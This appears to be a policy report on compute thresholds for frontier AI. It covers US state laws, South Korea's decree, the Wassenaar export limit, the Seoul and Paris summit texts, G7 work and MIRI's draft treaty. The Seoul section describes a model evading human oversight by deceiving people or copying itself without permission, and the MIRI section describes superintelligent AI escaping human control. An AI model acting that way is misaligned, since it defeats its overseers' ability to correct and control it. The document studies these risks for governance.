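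In California, compute determines whether a developer has duties. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. Only developers above this revenue threshold face civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

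The legislators knew this would leave gaps. They wrote in the act's findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may then be needed.

In its yearly review of the act's definitions, California's Department of Technology must aim for ones that developers can apply before training or deployment, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold does well on all three, whereas a capability threshold does badly on the first. The department must also align its proposals with any federal definition, where doing so is consistent with the act's purposes. A California State Assembly analysis describes the department's role as offering guidance to the legislature, which would have to pass another law to change the figure.

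New York at first tried to combine compute with cost in its RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025. The State Senate's original text covered a model above 10^26 operations only if the compute had also cost more than $100 million at published cloud prices. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, a run of exactly 10^26 cost about $70 million, so a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 to meet both conditions. That number would have risen every year as computing became cheaper, without anyone amending the law.

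New York's original act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, which addressed one of the main weaknesses of compute thresholds. The amended definition, which the governor approved in March 2026, has no such clause. New York adopted California's definition of a frontier model and, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains, replaced its spending test for large developers with California's revenue test. The change gave companies a common rule in two large states but removed New York's better treatment of distillation.

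New York kept some differences. Under the amended RAISE Act, developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and large developers face penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The regulator will publish a list of those that have filed, so outsiders can see which companies accept that the law covers them, which nobody can do with the Hiroshima code.

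Illinois followed in July 2026 with an act based largely on the other two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The act adds yearly independent audits, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a first among the states.

A clear figure has not settled every argument about scope. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, still lists which companies to cover among California's important decisions. Congress could also override state AI laws for three years under a draft bill that two members, one from each party, published in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

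### South Korea's extra condition

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. According to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, the act leaves many technical details to decrees that the science ministry prepares. The government can therefore change the compute figure without a new law.

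The decree applies to systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP in total. Their operators may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life, and report to the ministry on how they do so, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). But ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that a system must also represent state-of-the-art technology to be covered, and Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* reports that the ministry's draft safety notice added risk-based criteria.

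The Korean rule thus combines a compute threshold with an adjective much like the one in the Hiroshima code, so a model can drop out of the rule once others overtake it. However, a developer above 10^26 can still dispute whether its model is state of the art. The stakes are low for now, because the maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any.

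ZwillGen's summary also gives the figure as operations per second. The same confusion appeared in the European debate of 2023. A developer would need about 320 billion A100 chips to perform 10^26 operations in one second.

### Was the tenfold gap the obstacle?

The EU and US figures differ by a factor of ten. This could explain why joint texts avoid the subject, depending on which figures existed when officials drafted each text.

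The gap can't explain the Hiroshima code, because only the American figure existed when the G7 leaders welcomed the code on 30 October 2023.

The explanation fits Seoul much better. By May 2024 the American order had been in force for almost seven months, and the EU's legislators had agreed on 10^25. The Council of the EU gave final approval to the AI Act on 21 May, the same day the companies' commitments came out. If the Seoul text had used 10^26, European governments would have endorsed one figure and enacted another within hours. The American companies, for their part, would have had to accept a figure ten times lower than their own government's if the text had used 10^25.

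Both figures were also in place when the G7 agreed on the OECD questionnaire at the end of 2024. When the OECD revised the form in May 2026, the EU still used 10^25, while California and South Korea used 10^26. But this difference is a poor explanation for the form's lack of a threshold, because a questionnaire can ask for a range without setting one.

Even at Seoul, the gap was not insurmountable. The largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate the frontier takes

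log(10) ÷ log(4) ≈ 1.7 years

to move from one figure to the other. The two governments disagreed by about 20 months of growth. They could have listed both numbers as tiers, or asked each company to use the figure that applied in its home country, much as the Seoul text already did with advice from "home governments". The gap probably made a single number unattractive in May 2024. It can't explain why the drafters used no number at all.

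### Why later laws chose 10^26

California, New York and South Korea all adopted 10^26 after the federal order was revoked, but they did not reach the number independently. New York's definition is identical to California's, as the law firm Davis Polk notes, and California's uses the order's wording. South Korean officials said they had considered overseas trends, and gave the American standard of 10^26 as their example.

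Copying an existing figure was sensible because a developer that works in several places can do one calculation instead of four, and a legislature avoids a fight over a new number. But three governments that copy a figure have not each made their own judgement about where danger begins.

A shared number does not produce shared coverage either. Suppose a company with annual revenue of $200 million trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and offers it everywhere:

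- in the EU, it has the full set of duties for systemic risk, whatever its revenue, unless it rebuts the presumption;
- in California, and in New York from January 2027, it has to publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents, but it needs no safety framework and is exempt from the main penalties;
- in South Korea, it has duties only if the model is also state of the art and meets the risk criterion.

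If the company had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP instead, only the EU's rules for systemic risk would apply.

The more useful agreement is about which compute to count. The EU, California and New York all include fine-tuning and other training after the first long run, and South Korea's decree also refers to cumulative compute. Governments that wanted a shared figure today could start from broadly similar counting methods, which they did not have in 2023.

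### The export limit on computers

Governments have agreed on a number for computing power before, in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The arrangement dates from 1996 and succeeded the committee through which Western countries restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. Its 42 states keep a common list of weapons and civilian goods with military uses, and each state controls exports of the listed items under its own laws.

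The list includes digital computers above a certain "adjusted peak performance". To calculate it, an exporter takes the highest speed at which each processor can add and multiply 64-bit numbers, multiplies that speed by a weight, and adds up the results:

adjusted peak performance = Σ (weight × speed).

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. Scores are in trillions of weighted operations per second. A machine that performs 100 trillion operations a second scores 90 if it uses vector processors and 30 if it does not. The limit is 70, so only the machine with vector processors would be on the list.

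The participating states have raised the limit repeatedly, from 0.75 in 2006 to 29 in 2017 and later to 70. Without these increases, the list would by now cover ordinary office equipment. All the G7 countries, South Korea, India and Russia take part, but China and the United Arab Emirates do not. Four of the six countries where the original Seoul signatories were based therefore use the same limit.

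The Wassenaar Arrangement complicates the argument that a voluntary text doesn't need a figure. It is not a treaty, and its members decide by consensus, yet its control list contains a precise number that they have kept roughly up to date for two decades. They need the number because they copy the list into national law. An exporter that ships a listed computer without a licence breaks its own country's law, so it must be able to tell beforehand whether its product is on the list.

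A training threshold would be harder to share in this way. Speed is a fixed property of a machine, which an exporter can look up and a customs officer can check before the goods leave. A training total depends on how long the machines run, and outsiders may never see the records. Executive Order 14110, for example, also required companies to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster performs 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. A cluster half as fast needs 23 days, so a limit on speed delays a large training run without preventing it.

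Training a model also doesn't require anything to cross a border. Export controls apply to transfers, and the nearest equivalent is sending the finished model's weights abroad. The Biden administration tried to control this in January 2025 with a rule requiring licences to export the unpublished weights of certain models trained with 10^26 operations or more. In May, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

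The Wassenaar figure is also a poor measure of AI hardware. It counts only 64-bit arithmetic, but developers train models mostly with shorter numbers, which chips process much faster. The A100 chip performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second but only 9.7 trillion standard 64-bit ones. When the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, it devised a different measure and acted outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Any member, including Russia, could have blocked a change made within the arrangement.

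The most important thing that these laws and the Wassenaar list had and the voluntary texts lacked was probably an authority to apply the figure. Penalties range from about $20,000 in South Korea to hundreds of millions of euros in the EU, so a figure can evidently be worth including even when the penalty for ignoring it is small. Amendment procedures also vary, from a ministerial decision to the consent of 42 governments. But in every case a public body had the job of deciding who was above the threshold. The Wassenaar states agreed on the number together and left their national licensing offices to apply it, without creating a new international body. The G7 governments could have copied this arrangement only once they had national offices with a use for a compute figure.

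## Have governments moved towards shared thresholds since Seoul?

In May 2024, 27 states and the EU planned to work out thresholds for severe AI risk before a summit in Paris in February 2025. They published none, and the main summit and G7 texts since then don't contain any. Governments have made more progress towards testing models in comparable ways, which any shared capability threshold would require.

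### What the ministers promised

In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024), ministers said they intended to identify thresholds at which the risks from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. This is a weak promise because ministers could fail to develop proposals without breaking it, and any they did develop would only have gone forward for consideration.

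The UK government made the plan sound firmer by announcing in its press release that countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers had not called the thresholds shared. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, said that companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and that countries would together set the point at which risks became severe.

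The ministers also listed what governments might consider when they assess a model:

- its capabilities, limitations and tendencies;
- its safeguards, including how well they withstand attack;
- how people might use or misuse it;
- the setting in which it operates;
- its reach.

The ministers' list does not name training compute, although "other relevant risk factors" could include it, as in the companies' commitments of the day before. The list does include reach, which the companies' version omits. Reach is easy to express as a number, such as a count of users, so the ministers evidently did not object to measures of scale as such. They mentioned chips only in a passage on the environment, which encourages developers to use low-power ones.

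The ministers came closest to a threshold when they described two abilities that could pose severe risks. The first is a model meaningfully helping non-state groups to make, obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. The second is a model evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. To use the first as a threshold, governments would have had to decide how much help is "meaningful", which the companies also left open in their own frameworks.

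### What reached Paris

There is no record of a joint proposal from the signatories. The nearest thing to one was the OECD's survey of experts, followed by a two-hour session that the OECD and the UK's AI Safety Institute organised on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened. The session was part of a scientific conference at an engineering school outside Paris.

The OECD agenda cited the Seoul ambition, but experts were to discuss the more basic question of whether thresholds could be a useful way to put shared ideas about risk into practice. The first panel, called "Why (or why not) thresholds?", took place more than eight months after ministers had planned to identify thresholds. The speakers at the event included officials from the EU and Britain, staff from Google DeepMind and Meta, and specialists in nuclear and aviation safety. No speaker represented the American or Chinese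 government.

Participants also compared frontier AI with the nuclear and aviation industries, which set precise limits on the probability of failure. The organisers' example was the American aviation limit cited by Koessler and colleagues, one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can't establish such a number by testing alone. To be 95% confident of it, they would need about three billion hours of flight without a failure, or more than 300,000 years for a single aircraft. They rely heavily on calculation instead. Suppose an aircraft is lost only if three independent systems fail in the same hour, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in that hour. The chance of losing the aircraft is then

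(1/1,000) × (1/1,000) × (1/1,000) = one in a billion.

An AI model doesn't have separate parts with known failure rates that an engineer could multiply in this way. According to the organisers' account, participants also said such limits are harder to set for AI because frontier systems keep changing and have little history of incidents to learn from, and because they are general-purpose, which means nobody can list everything that might go wrong.

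It is unclear what unit AI thresholds should use in place of aviation's flight hour. If a limit of one in a billion applied to each conversation with a model, and people held a billion conversations a day, the limit would permit about one catastrophe a day. Some participants replied that the nuclear industry was also new when it began to discuss thresholds, which is a good argument for starting early but doesn't establish what the number should be.

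Participants also warned that a precise probability can hide a value judgement about how much safety is enough. They saw some agreement among developers on which dangers to cover, but cautioned against applying the same standard to every danger, because there is much more evidence about cybercrime than about AI systems acting on their own. The organisers finished with a list of open questions, including how to measure each type of threshold and what to do when a model crosses one.

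The Paris summit adopted no threshold, and no government has published the reason. It may be partly that safety was less prominent than at the first summit in the series, which Britain had devoted to the subject. In Paris, safety had a working group within a single track, called "Trust in AI".

Politics was probably the larger obstacle. The United States and Britain declined to sign even the summit's general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which about 60 other countries accepted. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Britain objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

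The British and American governments had both changed since Seoul. On the day of the Ministerial Statement, Rishi Sunak called the election that his party went on to lose, and President Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit. The change in Washington probably mattered more, because the new British government continued the work on thresholds, as the session of 7 February showed. The United States would not agree even to general principles at Paris, so the host had little prospect of getting it to accept a limit on risk.

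### From thresholds to comparable tests

For the rest of 2025 the G7 concentrated on the economic benefits of AI. At their June summit in Canada, the leaders promised to work together to boost growth and improve public services through AI, and to deal with its social and environmental harms, according to CADE's *G7 Leaders issue joint statement on AI for prosperity*. In December the G7 (2025) industry and digital ministers met in Montréal to advance "economic competitiveness and prosperity".

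Governments were interested in technology, but they were using the G7 for purposes other than setting shared thresholds. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, counts 47% of the commitments in the leaders' June declarations as digital.

The New Delhi summit in February 2026 did not revive the Seoul plan. Its declaration was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI. Developers made new voluntary commitments there, but these concerned testing in more languages and statistics on how people use AI, neither of which needs a threshold.

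The first sign of a new process came on 29 May 2026, when the G7 digital ministers met in Paris and agreed to start discussions on making frameworks for assessing AI risk easier to compare. The discussions would include the OECD and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government testing bodies. The ministers' declaration contains no thresholds or figures. Making frameworks comparable is less ambitious than the Seoul plan, because countries can compare their assessments without agreeing on how much risk is too much.

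The May declaration treats computing power as something that companies compete for and developing countries need more of. It separately supports the voluntary sharing of methods for measuring the energy and resources that AI models require. That work is meant to reduce waste, but if a developer disclosed how much energy a training run used, and on which chips, outsiders would have most of what they need to estimate its training compute.

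When the G7 leaders met at Evian in June, they said less than their ministers had. One paragraph of the G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) deals with frontier models. In it, the leaders ask finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and risks, and a group of cybersecurity experts to share information and good practice. It contains no threshold and no plan to develop one. Bitter also quotes an agreement at Evian to share data, "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models, but this too concerns methods rather than limits.

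The G7 went further on 20 October, after its digital ministers met online. Akinai reports that in the chair's statement, France called for coordinated and convergent approaches to understanding frontier risks and sharing information about incidents. Ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before a model reaches the market. The statement lists existing bodies whose work could help, including the international standards organisations ISO and IEC and the European bodies CEN-CENELEC and ETSI. A standard from one of these bodies could contain a compute figure, which companies would take into account under the Seoul commitments.

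The statement also raises the possibility of a high-level group whose main purpose would be to coordinate the G7's work on frontier AI, which is now split among four groups covering digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs. Ministers did not decide to create the group, and Akinai's account does not mention setting thresholds as part of its role.

### The Paris declaration of November 2026

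On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies issued the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, which goes beyond the G7's wording (Government.nl, 2026). They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. If they do, outsiders could compare models much more easily than they can with the OECD's questionnaire.

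The declaration still has no threshold. It does not define a frontier model, by compute or in any other way, and it leaves safety standards to "competent national authorities". A numerical threshold therefore applies only in countries whose law sets one, such as France, Finland and the Netherlands, which are covered by the EU's figure of 10^25 FLOP.

The gap is most noticeable in the passage on shutdowns. Developers promise to have mechanisms that can stop their models, including during training and internal use, but they do not say what would make them use these mechanisms. An action threshold would specify this. The Seoul commitments are firmer on the point because each company at least promised to set its own thresholds.

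The next day, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, had complained that the declaration lacked teeth. The criticism is fair on thresholds. But a common framework for evaluation could help governments reach a shared capability threshold, because they must first agree on how to test for the capability.

Verification seems to have been a late addition. In the version that the Dutch government published on 10 November, the signatories describe an urgent need for results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published a day earlier, has the same sentence without verification. The experts the OECD surveyed had rated outside verification as the most important quality of a threshold, so the addition is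 welcome, but the signatories do not explain who would verify what.

### Washington and Beijing

The list of governments in Paris was much shorter than in Seoul. By 10 November it contained Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Only five of these had joined the Ministerial Statement in 2024. The United States, Germany, Italy and South Korea had signed in Seoul but were not on the Paris list, and neither was the EU. Five of the sixteen original Seoul companies signed the new text: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI were not on the list. The declaration remained open, so absence from the list in the first two days does not mean that a government or company refused to sign.

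The American absence fits a pattern that began with the Paris summit of 2025. The wording of the October chair's statement may be another sign of this pattern. Akinai reports that in the statement the French presidency recognises, in its own name, that the risks of frontier models are inherently global because the models cross borders in their development, use and effects. About three weeks later, the signatories in Paris adopted almost the same sentence as their own. France may have spoken only for itself in October because at least one G7 member would not accept the sentence, though a chair's statement often separates the chair's views from the group's.

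The Trump administration has resisted a common rule that other governments would help to write, but it is willing to control powerful models itself. On 12 June 2026, three days before the Evian summit, it ordered Anthropic to suspend two models on grounds of national security, according to Bitter. B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), a Danish newspaper report, explains that the government wanted to keep foreigners from using the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by shutting off access worldwide. The order was more abrupt than anything the EU's AI Act would normally require.

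The split between the United States and China is a second obstacle. China took part in the Seoul discussions in person but did not sign the Ministerial Statement. It did sign the Paris statement of February 2025, which the United States refused to sign. The G7 excludes China, and Bitter sees that exclusion as the main unanswered question about the group's claim to speak for the world.

The split matters less for a reporting threshold than for a limit on training or release. The G7 could use a shared figure to decide which of its own developers should report, without China's involvement. But a limit that stopped training or release would hold back only companies in participating countries, and their governments would expect Chinese developers to catch up. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2026 for refusing to pause alone.

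### Access to American models

The suspension of Anthropic's models changed what the other G7 governments wanted from the Evian summit. They had just learned that Washington could cut off their access to leading models without notice. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the EU and the US had a common interest in people and businesses being able to use the best models safely.

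If the US can decide who receives a model, partner governments asking for access may hesitate to press for a threshold that American companies dislike. No official has said this publicly, so it is an inference from the timing. The scheme also did not need a compute figure, because the American government had identified the restricted models by name.

Access could eventually encourage shared rules. The US would want to know that a partner could keep a powerful model secure, and the partner would want to see test results before using it in a bank or a hospital. If the scheme grew to cover many models, officials might want a simple way to decide which ones needed approval. The Biden administration used a threshold of 10^26 training operations for that purpose in its short-lived rule on exporting model weights.

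Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke to G7 counterparts in September about an international "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, a body he once chaired that coordinates financial regulation among the world's largest economies.

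The Financial Stability Board publishes a yearly list of banks whose failure could damage the global economy. To compile it, regulators require banks above a certain size to report a set of indicators, then use these to score each bank and decide which to list. Heim and Koessler would combine compute with capability tests in roughly the same way, using compute to select which models to test. A similar board for AI could also update its compute threshold every year, which no G7 body can do now.

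Solomon does not appear to have proposed a compute figure, and the board does not exist yet. In October, Canada and Britain took a smaller step by renewing a partnership between their AI institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out plans to collaborate on technical standards and explore coordinated evaluations.

### What the heads of the laboratories proposed

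Two unnamed people told CNBC that, at a private lunch during the Evian summit, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum for testing. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no binding commitments followed.

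Altman's forum would depend on testing models, which suggests capability thresholds rather than compute thresholds. The plan from Amodei and Hassabis is mainly about who should lead. A coalition could adopt either kind of threshold, and the reported proposal does not specify which.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all base their safety frameworks on capability thresholds, and all have stopped using compute multiples to decide when to test again. In November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits based on loss and other measurements. So none of the three companies is asking governments for a shared compute figure as its main safeguard.

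### A draft treaty with a number

The best-known proposal for an international agreement centred on a compute limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the race towards superintelligent AI. Under its draft agreement, published in November 2025, states would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The United States and China would lead the coalition enforcing the agreement.

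The upper figure in MIRI's draft, 10^24 FLOP, is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and training Llama 3.1 405B took about 38 times MIRI's figure. The draft would ban developers from crossing 10^24, whereas the EU requires developers that cross its threshold to test their models and reduce the risks. MIRI's figure is therefore an action threshold of the kind that Heim and Koessler advise against.

The difference comes from MIRI's belief that a superintelligent system could escape human control and cause human extinction. If so, testing the finished model may be too late, and governments need a limit they can apply before training starts. A ban at 10^24 would also stop many harmless models, but MIRI accepts this because it considers the mistake of allowing a dangerous one irreversible. Readers who think the danger is smaller or more remote will find the ban much too strict.

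Because the parties would not trust one another, the draft relies on inspecting hardware. States would have to place any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors in a monitored facility. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so 16 of them can perform 1.6 × 10^16. At full speed, they would reach the two figures in

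10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^5 seconds, or about a week, and

10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years.

A developer with an unmonitored cluster could therefore exceed the lower figure quite easily, but would need a long time to exceed the upper one. It could speed this up by secretly linking several small clusters, so inspectors would also have to trace where chips go after they leave the factory. New production is easier to track than the many chips already in use, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

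Better algorithms would weaken the limit, as they weaken any fixed compute threshold. At a sixfold improvement each year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would have taken about 4.6 × 10^23 three years later, less than half of MIRI's limit. To address this, the draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The ban closes the gap in principle, but inspectors would find a new training method much harder to detect than a building full of chips, because researchers can test many ideas on a handful of processors.

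MIRI acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. Its draft would require the United States and China to accept inspections of their data centres and limits on their research. By 10 November 2026, neither country had signed the Paris declaration, whose promises are much looser.
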